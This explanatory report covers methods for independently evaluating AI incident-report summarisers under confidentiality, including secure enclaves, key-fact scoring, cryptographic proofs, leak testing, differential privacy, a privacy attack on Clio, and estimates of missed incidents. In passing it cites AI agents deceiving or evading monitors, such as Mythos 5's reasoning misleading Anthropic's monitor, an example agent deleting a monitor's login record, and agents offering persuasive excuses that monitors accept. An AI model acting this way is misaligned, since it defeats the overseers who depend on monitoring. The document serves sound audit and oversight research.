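In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset instead of a confidential one. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Anthropic and the institute both approved the code before it ran in an enclave with an H100 GPU.

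Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and have an enclave enforce the agreement. Because both the model and the data were public, it did not show whether either organisation would trust an enclave with a real secret.

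A University of Cambridge prototype came closer to this problem because one of its benchmarks tested summarisation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in an enclave that published each result with hashes of the model, test code and test data, so a developer could not later attach a good result to a different model. But the enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), so it handled 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

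The model also had to be compressed to fit the enclave's memory. The compressed model's summaries scored 0.47 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.58 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two set-ups. An evaluator who tested a compressed summariser this way might blame the system for faults that the developer's staff never encounter.

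The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, was tested on reserve questions from AILuminate that no model had processed before. AILuminate is a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether models give harmful answers. The test ran in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud, and staff from AVERI, the non-profit that proposed the audit framework with four assurance levels, decrypted and graded the model's answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a similar test with its own private questions.

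According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but give no scores for the model. They also acknowledge several gaps:

- Gemini runs on some proprietary code, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and accepted this.
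- Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google therefore owned the model, hosted the enclave and took part in the verification, but it was also the party from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Enclaves normally protect users because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data. That protection is weaker when the cloud company is a party to the test. The pilot protects well against accidents, such as test questions ending up in logs and then in training data, but less well against deliberate copying by Google, although there is no sign that Google attempted any.

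### A double-blind test of a summariser

AVERI's staff could read Gemini's answers because the answers contained nothing Google needed to hide from them. A summary of a confidential report is also confidential, so an outside evaluator can't read most of a summariser's outputs. Nobody appears to have run a double-blind test under this restriction, so the design below is a proposal adapted from the pilot.

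1. The two sides agree on the number of reports, the scores that will come out and how to round them. An independent cloud company hosts the enclave.
2. The developer uploads 200 real reports and the complete summariser, with its model, prompts, search steps and sub-agents.
3. The evaluator uploads its scoring rules, a judge model, and 50 planted reports with their key facts.
4. A short open-source program, which both sides have read and approved, shuffles the 250 reports and gives them to the summariser one at a time. The summariser has no network connection and keeps nothing in memory from one report to the next.
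5. The judge model scores each summary against the key facts for that report.
6. The program releases one table of scores, signed together with hashes of the reports, the summariser and the scoring rules. It also sends the evaluator the 50 summaries of planted reports.

In this design, the evaluator keeps the judge's instructions and the planted reports as data, separate from the code, so the developer can read the whole program without seeing them. The design still needs the strict limit on outputs, because the evaluator could use a hidden scoring rule to find out what a report contains.

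The enclave also stops the developer from rerunning the summariser on planted reports and returning the best results, because the developer's staff never see those reports and the program runs the summariser once on each. The mock data helps the evaluator match the planted reports to the format of the developer's real ones.

The table might look like this, with invented figures.

| | 50 planted reports | 200 real reports |
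|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Critical coverage | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Faithfulness | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Severity rated too low | 4 (8%) | 30 (15%) |

The evaluator can check the middle column by hand, because it wrote those reports and has the summaries, but it can't do this for the real reports in the right-hand column. Coverage may be lower on the real reports because they are harder to summarise, or because someone chose a poor set of key facts for them.

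Memory also limits which models can be tested this way. The pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which at one byte per parameter can hold a model of somewhat under 80 billion parameters. The largest models are far bigger, and Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many chips to future work. A developer whose summariser runs on its largest model would have to wait for such enclaves or test a smaller version, which would be a different summariser.

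The test also provides little evidence of how well a developer finds incidents. A developer's search may cover hundreds of millions of transcripts, while the enclave in this design receives 200 reports that someone has already found. The attestation shows which files entered the enclave, but not whether they were genuine or complete.

### Who decides what a summary should contain?

The test needs a list of key facts for each of the 200 real reports, but no outsider can read the reports to write it. Either the judge model can read each report inside the enclave and list the facts before it sees the summary, or the developer's own staff, who already have clearance to read the reports, can write the lists before the test.

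| | Judge model in the enclave | Developer's cleared staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | All 200 | Usually a sample, because of the time needed |
| Knowledge of the developer's systems | Only what the reports contain | Good |
| Main risk | It overlooks the same facts as the summariser | They leave out facts that embarrass the developer |
| Scoring rules | Stay secret | Staff have to know the rules for key facts |
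| Ways to check | Planted reports, inserted facts, a second judge | Planted reports, comparison with the judge |

A language model in an enclave can already answer people's questions about a text they are not allowed to read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype in which one party supplies a private document and others ask free-text questions about it. Listing key facts is a similar task but takes more judgement, because the model has to decide what matters as well as what is true.

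The judge's most worrying fault would be one it shares with the summariser. METR's two analysis agents, for example, ran on the same model and both understated an agent's deception. If the judge leaves such deception off its list of key facts, a summary that also omits it gets full marks. A judge from a different developer makes this less likely. The evaluator could also run two judges from different developers and have the program release the share of key facts on which they agree, although both could still make the same mistake.

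Planted reports directly measure how many key facts the judge finds, but only in invented text. To measure this on real text, the program could copy 100 real reports inside the enclave and insert one serious fact into each copy, such as "The agent then deleted the monitor's record of the login." If the judge lists the inserted fact for 85 of the 100 reports, it finds about 85% of such facts, with a 95% interval from roughly 77% to 91%. It may find a smaller share of the facts already in the reports, because an inserted sentence can stand out from the text around it.

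The same 100 copies can test the summariser without any list of key facts. The program runs the summariser on them, and the judge only has to check whether each summary mentions the deleted record. Models are much better at this than at noticing unprompted that something is missing. However, the result covers only the kinds of facts that the evaluator thought to insert.

Staff know which systems matter and what an odd line in a log means, but writing the lists takes time. Experts on the US maritime near-miss project could review about three short reports an hour, and at that rate two people would each need about 67 hours to review 200 reports. Staff also work for the company whose failures the reports describe. They might leave out the eight weeks in which nobody read an alert, perhaps without intending to mislead, because they consider it an internal matter.

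An evaluator can test whether the staff leave out embarrassing facts by planting reports among those they receive. It would write 20 reports with six critical facts each, three that reflect badly on the developer and three that don't. Suppose the staff list 57 of the 60 neutral facts (95%) but only 42 of the 60 embarrassing ones (70%). The evaluator then has good reason to think that their lists for the real reports also leave out too many embarrassing facts. These planted reports must be different from the ones in the enclave, because the staff will have read them.

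Using both is probably best. The judge writes lists for all 200 reports, and staff write lists for 40 reports that the evaluator picks at random. The developer uploads the staff's lists before the summariser runs, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the summaries. The program then scores the 40 summaries against both sets of lists.

For example, coverage on all 200 reports is 0.76 when measured against the judge's lists. On the 40 shared reports, it is 0.77 against the judge's lists and 0.70 against the staff's. The judge's lists seem to inflate coverage by about 0.07, perhaps because they contain many easy facts that the summariser also picks up. Subtracting this from 0.76 gives a corrected estimate of 0.69. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across reports, the correction has a margin of error of about 0.03. The correction follows the same principle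 as using claims that people have labelled to correct a judge's error rate.

The correction assumes that the staff's lists are the better ones. If staff leave out awkward facts that the summariser also tends to omit, coverage measured against their lists will be too high, and the correction will make the summariser look better than it is. The evaluator should therefore publish the coverage measured against both sets of lists and the results from the planted reports, not just the corrected figure.

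When the two sets of lists differ greatly on a report, the scores can't show which is right. The two sides could agree in advance to let an intermediary of the kind Bucknall and colleagues suggest read a few such reports. That person would still be an outsider reading confidential text, but might need to read only five or ten reports instead of 200.

### Proofs and encrypted computation

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the secret data but shows that someone carried out a computation on it correctly. In principle, a developer could publish a fingerprint of its reports and then prove that the agreed summariser and judge produced the published scores from exactly those reports. Anyone could check the proof later without trusting a chip manufacturer or cloud company. The proof would not show that the reports were honest or that the judge was any good.

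Such proofs have recently become feasible for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply while hiding the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. This takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

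FlashProve does not yet suit a summariser test. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, enough for the Tolland report but not for a transcript of several million. The person checking a proof also needs the prompt and the reply, which here are the confidential report and its summary. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. A developer could therefore cut off a summary before an awkward sentence and still prove that the model wrote what remains.

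Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. For models of about 32 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. But Sable's proofs reveal some values from inside the computation (they are not zero-knowledge), so they would be a poor choice for confidential reports.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that keeps prompts hidden and works with models as companies normally run them. The tests so far have used much smaller models than Maverick, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

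Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The company running the model fixes all the intermediate values of a computation in advance, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Fixing the values took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama 2 7B, compared with the 388 seconds they measured for a full proof with an older system. The revealed values include some of the model's weights, and others depend on the input text. Before using the method, a developer would have to find out what the revealed values give away about a report.

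*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. An evaluator could run its judge on encrypted reports on its own machines, and only the developer could decrypt the scores. According to Duddu and He, such private computation has been reported to take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, writing a 400-token list of key facts would take about 22 hours. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters this way on one H100, with an input of 128 tokens, less than half the length of the Tolland report.

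By comparison, an H100 enclave slows a model down by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues. A developer could still use proofs for spot checks, such as proving that the approved model wrote ten summaries of short reports. But FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, that version's most likely next word or word fragment matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. Over a whole summary the two would almost certainly diverge, so the developer would have to use the whole-number version for everyday summaries too.

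## Can summaries and test scores reveal confidential details?

Both summaries and test scores can reveal confidential details. In everyday use, a summariser may include details in a summary that should have been left out. Testing inside an enclave keeps the reports hidden but still releases a table of scores, and a reader may be able to work out from published scores what a report contains. An evaluator can test summaries for leaks directly, while preventing leaks through scores depends mostly on how the evaluator calculates and publishes them.

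### Testing a summariser for leaks

Telling a model to leave out personal details does not reliably keep them out of its summaries. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested six models on texts that included medical and legal documents. The models often leaked personal details, while people who wrote summaries with privacy in mind protected them much better.

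An evaluator can measure such leaks by putting *markers* in planted reports. A marker is an invented detail that appears nowhere else, such as a customer's name, a phone number or an access key, so any copy in a summary must come from the planted report. With 50 planted reports and four kinds of marker in each, the evaluator searches the summaries for 200 markers. If 6 appear, the leak rate is 3%. But all 6 might be access keys, which would mean the summariser copied 12% of the keys. The evaluator should therefore give a rate for each kind.

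A search for exact copies misses paraphrases. A summary that omits a carrier's name but mentions its home port and its new booking system may still identify it. The evaluator therefore also needs an attacker, a person or an AI model, who sees only the summary and tries to name the company, the person or the weakness. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) borrows a suitable standard from the UK's data protection regulator, the "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source. Anthropic also assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models.

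Invented companies have no public record, so the evaluator would have to supply background information, for example a directory of 20 fictitious carriers with short descriptions. One attacker gets the directory and the summaries, and a second gets only the directory. If the first names the right carrier in 40% of cases and the second in 10%, the summaries account for the 30-point difference.

### Discretion and coverage

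Leaving confidential details out of a summary also makes it less informative. Suppose experts list 12 key facts for the invented Tolland Freight report, including the carrier's name, the method of changing the booking number, and that the flaw has not been fixed. Four summaries all contain the other nine facts and differ only in how they describe the flaw.

| Description of the flaw | Coverage | What an attacker learns |
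|---|---|---|
| Tolland's system shows other customers' bookings to any user who changes the booking number | 12 of 12 (1.00) | The company and a working method |
| A carrier's system shows other customers' bookings to any user who changes the booking number | 11 of 12 (0.92) | A method to try on every carrier |
| A carrier's booking system has a flaw that is still open | 10 of 12 (0.83) | That some carrier has a flaw |
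| None | 9 of 12 (0.75) | Nothing about the flaw |

Ranking by coverage alone puts the most dangerous version first. To avoid this, the experts can decide before scoring which facts each group of readers must and must not get. For the public, the name and the method are forbidden until Tolland has fixed the flaw. The third version then contains all 10 required facts and neither of the two forbidden ones, while the last contains only 9 of the 10. The engineer who has to warn Tolland still needs all 12 facts.

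### Clio and its privacy audit

Anthropic built Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations, and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It handles users' chats rather than incident reports, but it also has to condense a large confidential collection without revealing individual cases. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how the system works in layers.

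1. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
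5. The system sorts the groups into broader ones, so an analyst can start from a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 invented conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second invented set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the invented conversations worse. Many incident reports concern break-ins and deception, so 84% may be the better guide to Clio's accuracy on them. Staff also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

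For the privacy audit, an AI auditor graded material from 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It found details that could identify a person or a specific group in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations, and none of the group descriptions. The team had tested the auditor by inserting fictional private details, similar to markers, into clean descriptions. It classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly.

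That test did not cover people who are identifiable from a combination of ordinary details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations among real public ones. Their attacker could add conversations to the collection and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio's output. With three other families of models, the figure was between 42% and 81%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 65%.

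In a further test, the attacker knew five symptoms and extracted the disease from 163 group descriptions. The AI auditor flagged none of these descriptions and gave its top privacy rating to more than half of them, partly because they contained no names. The attack was much less effective in larger collections. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded against only 2% of targets, but its answers for those were always right.

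Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical because it publishes the sampling period only after a study and draws a small random sample from a huge number of conversations. In 2026 it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the group descriptions from three studies. They could not identify any user, but they linked one description to a popular open-source project whose wording it echoed. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who learn a study's design from the researchers running it. Incident reports carry a more direct risk because people who misuse a developer's models write part of the transcripts. A leak test should therefore include reports that contain hostile text.

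Hiding the conversations also makes errors harder to find, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. The three studies came from outside teams, including METR, that saw only group descriptions and totals. The teams first tried their questions on public chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic also warned them that Claude will find a problem in every conversation, however minor, if the question requires it to name one.

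### What scores can give away

Suppose an evaluator publishes results for 200 incident reports. One affected company then asks for its case to be removed, and the evaluator publishes corrected results for the other 199.

| | 200 reports | 199 reports | What this reveals about the missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data exposed | 41 | 40 | It involved personal data |
| Severity rated too low | 30 | 29 | Its summary understated the severity |
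| Average coverage | 0.7600 | 0.7626 | 200 × 0.7600 − 199 × 0.7626 = 0.24, so its summary contained about a quarter of the key facts |

Anyone who knows which company withdrew can subtract one column from the other and learn that the company's incident exposed personal data, although neither column reveals any confidential details by itself.

A common precaution is a *minimum group size*, such as publishing no figure that covers fewer than 10 reports. Every figure in the table passes this rule, but the difference between two large groups still leaks information, so the rule has to apply to differences as well. Readers can also work out a suppressed figure by elimination. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, so exactly one showed high frustration. Merging the small category with its neighbour prevents this.

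Limiting the number of questions also helps. But an owner who can veto each question, as in the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, may not notice when two questions that are harmless separately reveal a score together. If March had only one incident, the average for all reports and the average for all reports outside March together reveal that incident's score. In principle, 200 well-chosen averages are enough to calculate all 200 individual scores. The two sides should therefore agree on the full list of scores in advance and check new requests against everything already published.

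Rounding can hide small differences. To two decimal places, average coverage is 0.76 in both columns. Rounding counts to the nearest ten turns both 30 and 29 into 30. But near a rounding boundary it makes the missing report more obvious, because 25 becomes 30 while 24 becomes 20.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* sets a mathematical limit on how much published results can depend on any one record, whatever else an attacker knows. It works by adding random noise. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

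Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr is the probability over the random noise, and a smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, the presence of one report can make a published result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as it would be without that report. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain incident is in the collection can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 10, the limit is above 99.99%, which is hardly any protection. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny number, delta, to the right-hand side.

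The noise added to a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One report can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. A true count of 40 will then come out between 37 and 43 about 95% of the time. For average coverage over 200 reports, the standard deviation is only 1.4 ÷ 200 = 0.007.

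Each published figure weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up. If a table contains 20 counts and the total epsilon must stay at 1, each count gets 0.05 and its noise has a standard deviation of about 28, which makes a count of 40 useless. Without a limit on the number of questions, an attacker could ask the same one 100 times and average away most of the noise.

### What the guarantee costs in quality

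*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, applies differential privacy to a simplified version of Clio. The system adds noise when it groups conversations, measures the groups, and counts keywords in each group. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the most frequent keywords, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on the model following an instruction to leave out private details.

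Quality fell sharply as protection increased. Liu and colleagues measured the share of topics found by the ordinary version that also appeared in Urania's output. It was 0.907 without noise, 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strictest. The number of groups dropped from about 3,700 to 300 between the weakest and strictest settings. The parts add up to a total epsilon of about 17 for the weakest setting and 5 for the strictest, so even the strictest was far looser than ε = 1.

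An AI judge nevertheless preferred the private descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although some of those descriptions were useless. For example, a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the loss of detail more than the judge did.

The Urania paper's own leakage test used a simple detector to guess whether a sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without noise. This attack is too weak to reveal much about either system, and the stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues is more informative. Against Clio running on Claude models, every disease the stronger attack named with confidence was correct. Against Urania,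 48% were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, although both ε values are too high to offer much formal protection.

Newer methods lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) turns each conversation into a row of categories and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. At ε = 1, an AI model using only this table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a public collection, compared with 6% using Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because it is designed for questions known in advance, whereas Urania is meant for open exploration.

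They also scored longer written answers. On invented conversations at ε = 1, 65% of the statements drawn from Urania's output were correct, but they covered only 18% of the findings they should have included. The noise caused more omissions than false statements. When conversations moved through many topics, SHIP failed to recover the longer sequences of topics even at ε = 10. An incident is usually a sequence of actions, so this could be a serious weakness in a summariser of transcripts.

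With enough data, summaries can be detailed even under strong privacy protection. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations about making images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total epsilon (ε) at or below 0.04, dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and still described about 800 groups, although the noise ruled out precise comparisons in part of the analysis. Publishing a single count at ε = 0.04 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 35. That hardly matters for a group of 10,000 conversations, but it would obscure the counts for most categories in a set of 200 incident reports.

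### Rare incidents and repeated secrets

Evaluators will often care most about the rarest cases. Suppose 3 of the 200 incidents were catastrophic and the summariser understated all of them. At ε = 1, the published count will fall between 0 and 6 about 95% of the time, and roughly one time in nine it will be closer to zero than to three. Reporting none instead of three could change a decision, whereas an error of two in a count of 40 rarely would. The noise added to average coverage for these three reports would have a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

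Less noise would give a clearer answer about the three incidents, but it would also reveal more about each one. An evaluator could instead publish noisy totals for the whole set and negotiate separately what to disclose about the catastrophic cases, ideally with the consent of the organisations affected.

Secrets that appear in many records have the opposite problem, because the noise hides them too little. Suppose 40 transcripts show agents exploiting the flaw in Tolland's booking system. Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether any one transcript is in the collection, but a published count of about 40 break-ins through booking numbers still reveals the method. For a secret in *k* records, the limit weakens from e^ε to e^(*k*ε), which at ε = 1 and *k* = 40 is no limit in practice. Urania has this weakness because it protects single conversations, not a user who has had many. Google's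 study of image-making also used the single conversation as its unit.

The developer can choose a larger unit, protecting everything about one company or incident together. If a company may appear in up to 40 transcripts, the noise in a count of transcripts has to be 40 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 57 at ε = 1. Merging the 40 transcripts into one incident before counting brings the standard deviation back to 1.4, as long as no company has more than one incident. But somebody first has to recognise that the transcripts belong together, which can be hard when about 700 agents took part, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

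## How can an outsider tell what was left out?

An incident can be absent from a developer's summaries because the summariser missed its record or because the developer never supplied it. An evaluator can use samples, planted reports and repeated searches to estimate how much a search misses, but only among the records it covered. To learn whether other records exist, the evaluator needs a trace of the full log that the developer could not have changed afterwards.

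### Reading a sample of what the search set aside

In Anthropic's widest search, a filter flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for Claude to review, which left about 472 million unreviewed. An evaluator could have people read a random sample of these. Lawyers do this when software sorts documents for a court case. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of relevant documents among those the software set aside.

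Suppose the evaluator reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finds no incident. If 0.1% of all unflagged transcripts contained one, the chance of drawing none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 472 million is 472,000, so hundreds of thousands of transcripts could still contain an incident. When a sample contains no incidents, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the sample size.

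| Unflagged transcripts read, with no incident found | Highest rate still possible | Transcripts with missed incidents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 0.125% | 590,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 472,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4,700 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 470 |
| 14 million | 0.00002% | 100 |

The number in the top row comes from legal practice. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and that some lawyers came to treat this as a standard sample size. That precision may be enough when several documents in a hundred are relevant, but for 472 million documents, a margin of 2 percentage points is more than 9 million documents.

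Reducing the limit to 100 would take a larger sample than the 9.2 million transcripts Claude reviewed. A model would have to read that sample, and would miss some incidents too. If it recognised 80% of the incidents, the limit would be about 125 instead of 100.

An evaluator can learn more from a smaller sample by drawing it from the transcripts most likely to contain serious incidents. Suppose 2 million of the unflagged transcripts came from hacking exercises, as all four of Anthropic's known incidents did. Finding no incidents in 60,000 of these would put the number missed in that group at about 100 at most, but the evaluator would learn nothing about the other 470 million. The evaluator should also sample the flagged transcripts that Claude judged harmless. Even if 3,000 of those contained no incidents, up to about 9,200 could still have been missed in that group.

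### How many planted reports does the search find?

Random samples are inefficient because incidents are rare. With planted transcripts, the evaluator knows exactly how many the search should find. If a developer's search finds 46 of 50 planted transcripts, its detection rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. With 200 planted transcripts and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 95%.

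Suppose the same search also found 40 real incidents. If real incidents are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 40 ÷ 0.92, or 43, in total, so the search missed 3 or 4. The ends of the interval give a range of 1 to 9 misses. The evaluator should also check which step lost the four planted transcripts, because a filter that discards them needs a different fix from a model that processes them but doesn't flag them.

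Real incidents may well be harder to find than planted ones. The closest evidence comes from software testing, where researchers plant bugs in programs to compare *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program altered inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 test programs, but none of the 50 real, publicly listed bugs in the same programs.

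Bundt and colleagues suggest that planted bugs are easier to find than real ones because they tend to lie close to the route a program normally takes through its code, which fuzzers explore first. Newer planting methods produced harder bugs, but these were still significantly easier to find than real ones. An invented incident could have a similar weakness if its author puts one obviously forbidden action in a prominent place.

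An evaluator can make planted incidents harder to detect by spreading the misconduct over several harmless-looking steps deep in a long transcript and giving the agent a plausible excuse. The evaluator can also plant a real incident that an earlier search missed, such as Anthropic's incident from January, with the details changed. Even then, it is safer to treat the detection rate for planted reports as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

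Evaluators also can't plant kinds of incident they haven't thought of. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) examines a simple way to estimate how common such unknown kinds are. The evaluator takes a random sample of incidents, counts the kinds that appear exactly once, and divides by the number of incidents in the sample. If 6 kinds appear once among 200 incidents, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 3%.

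In simulations with known answers, this estimate was slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction. With 25 observations, for example, it averaged 29.3% when the true figure was 27.7%. But the incidents a search finds are not a random sample of all incidents. If the search never finds a certain kind of incident, that kind does not affect the estimate.

### Comparing two searches

An evaluator can also estimate the number of missed incidents from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

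Suppose one search finds 40 incidents and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all incidents, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different incidents, so both missed about 4.

The simple formula can mislead when the numbers are small. In particular, it always gives zero misses if one search finds everything that the other found, as happened with Anthropic's two scans. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate. With *a* and *b* for the numbers that the two searches found and *c* for the overlap, it is:

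missed = (*a* − *c* + 1) × (*b* − *c* + 1) ÷ *c* = 17 × 7 ÷ 24 ≈ 5

Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 3.4, so the true number of misses could easily be 1 or 9.

Both formulas assume that the searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find. Two searches with the same model are likely to break these assumptions. Suppose there are 80 incidents, and in 30 of them the agent explains its conduct so persuasively that the model always accepts the excuse. Of the other 50, one search finds 40 (80%) and the other finds 30 (60%), with 24 in common. The estimate is again 50, and an evaluator could not tell from these three counts that another 30 incidents exist.

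This could happen in practice. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, and running the monitor twice would probably not have helped. Webster and Kemp warn that their method fails worst when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest, but they still consider a lower limit better than no estimate.

Using a different model for the second search helps, but it may miss some of the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture did so more often, and in one set of tests two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more when both were wrong, so using better models will not necessarily make the two searches more independent.

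In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an OpenAI model and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When the OpenAI model and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer and gave it consistently. The sample was small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from searching transcripts.

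A second search is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. If the first team reads transcripts, for example, the second could look for unexpected connections in network traffic. Neither team should see the other's results before both have finished.

The estimate can also be too high. If one search concentrates on hacking exercises and the other on office tasks, they will overlap little even if both are thorough. Failing to recognise that two records describe the same incident also raises the estimate. If the evaluator overlooked 2 of the 24 matches, the estimated total would rise from 50 to about 55.

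With more than two searches, the evaluator can use *Chao's estimator*, which allows for some incidents being harder to find than others. It squares the number of incidents that exactly one search found and divides by twice the number that exactly two found. If these numbers are 12 and 9, at least about 8 incidents (144 ÷ 18) are still missing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when people can stop reviewing documents. The more cautious version stops only when the upper end of the 95% interval also meets the target. In simulations, it found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods, with less work.

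### Was every record supplied?

The sampling and search methods would give a good result even if the developer had removed the worst transcripts beforehand. A developer may also supply an incomplete set without bad intent. In early August 2026, METR asked OpenAI for broader data on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI replied that reconstructing all of it would take substantial additional time. METR then had to work out from the agents' message board how much was missing.

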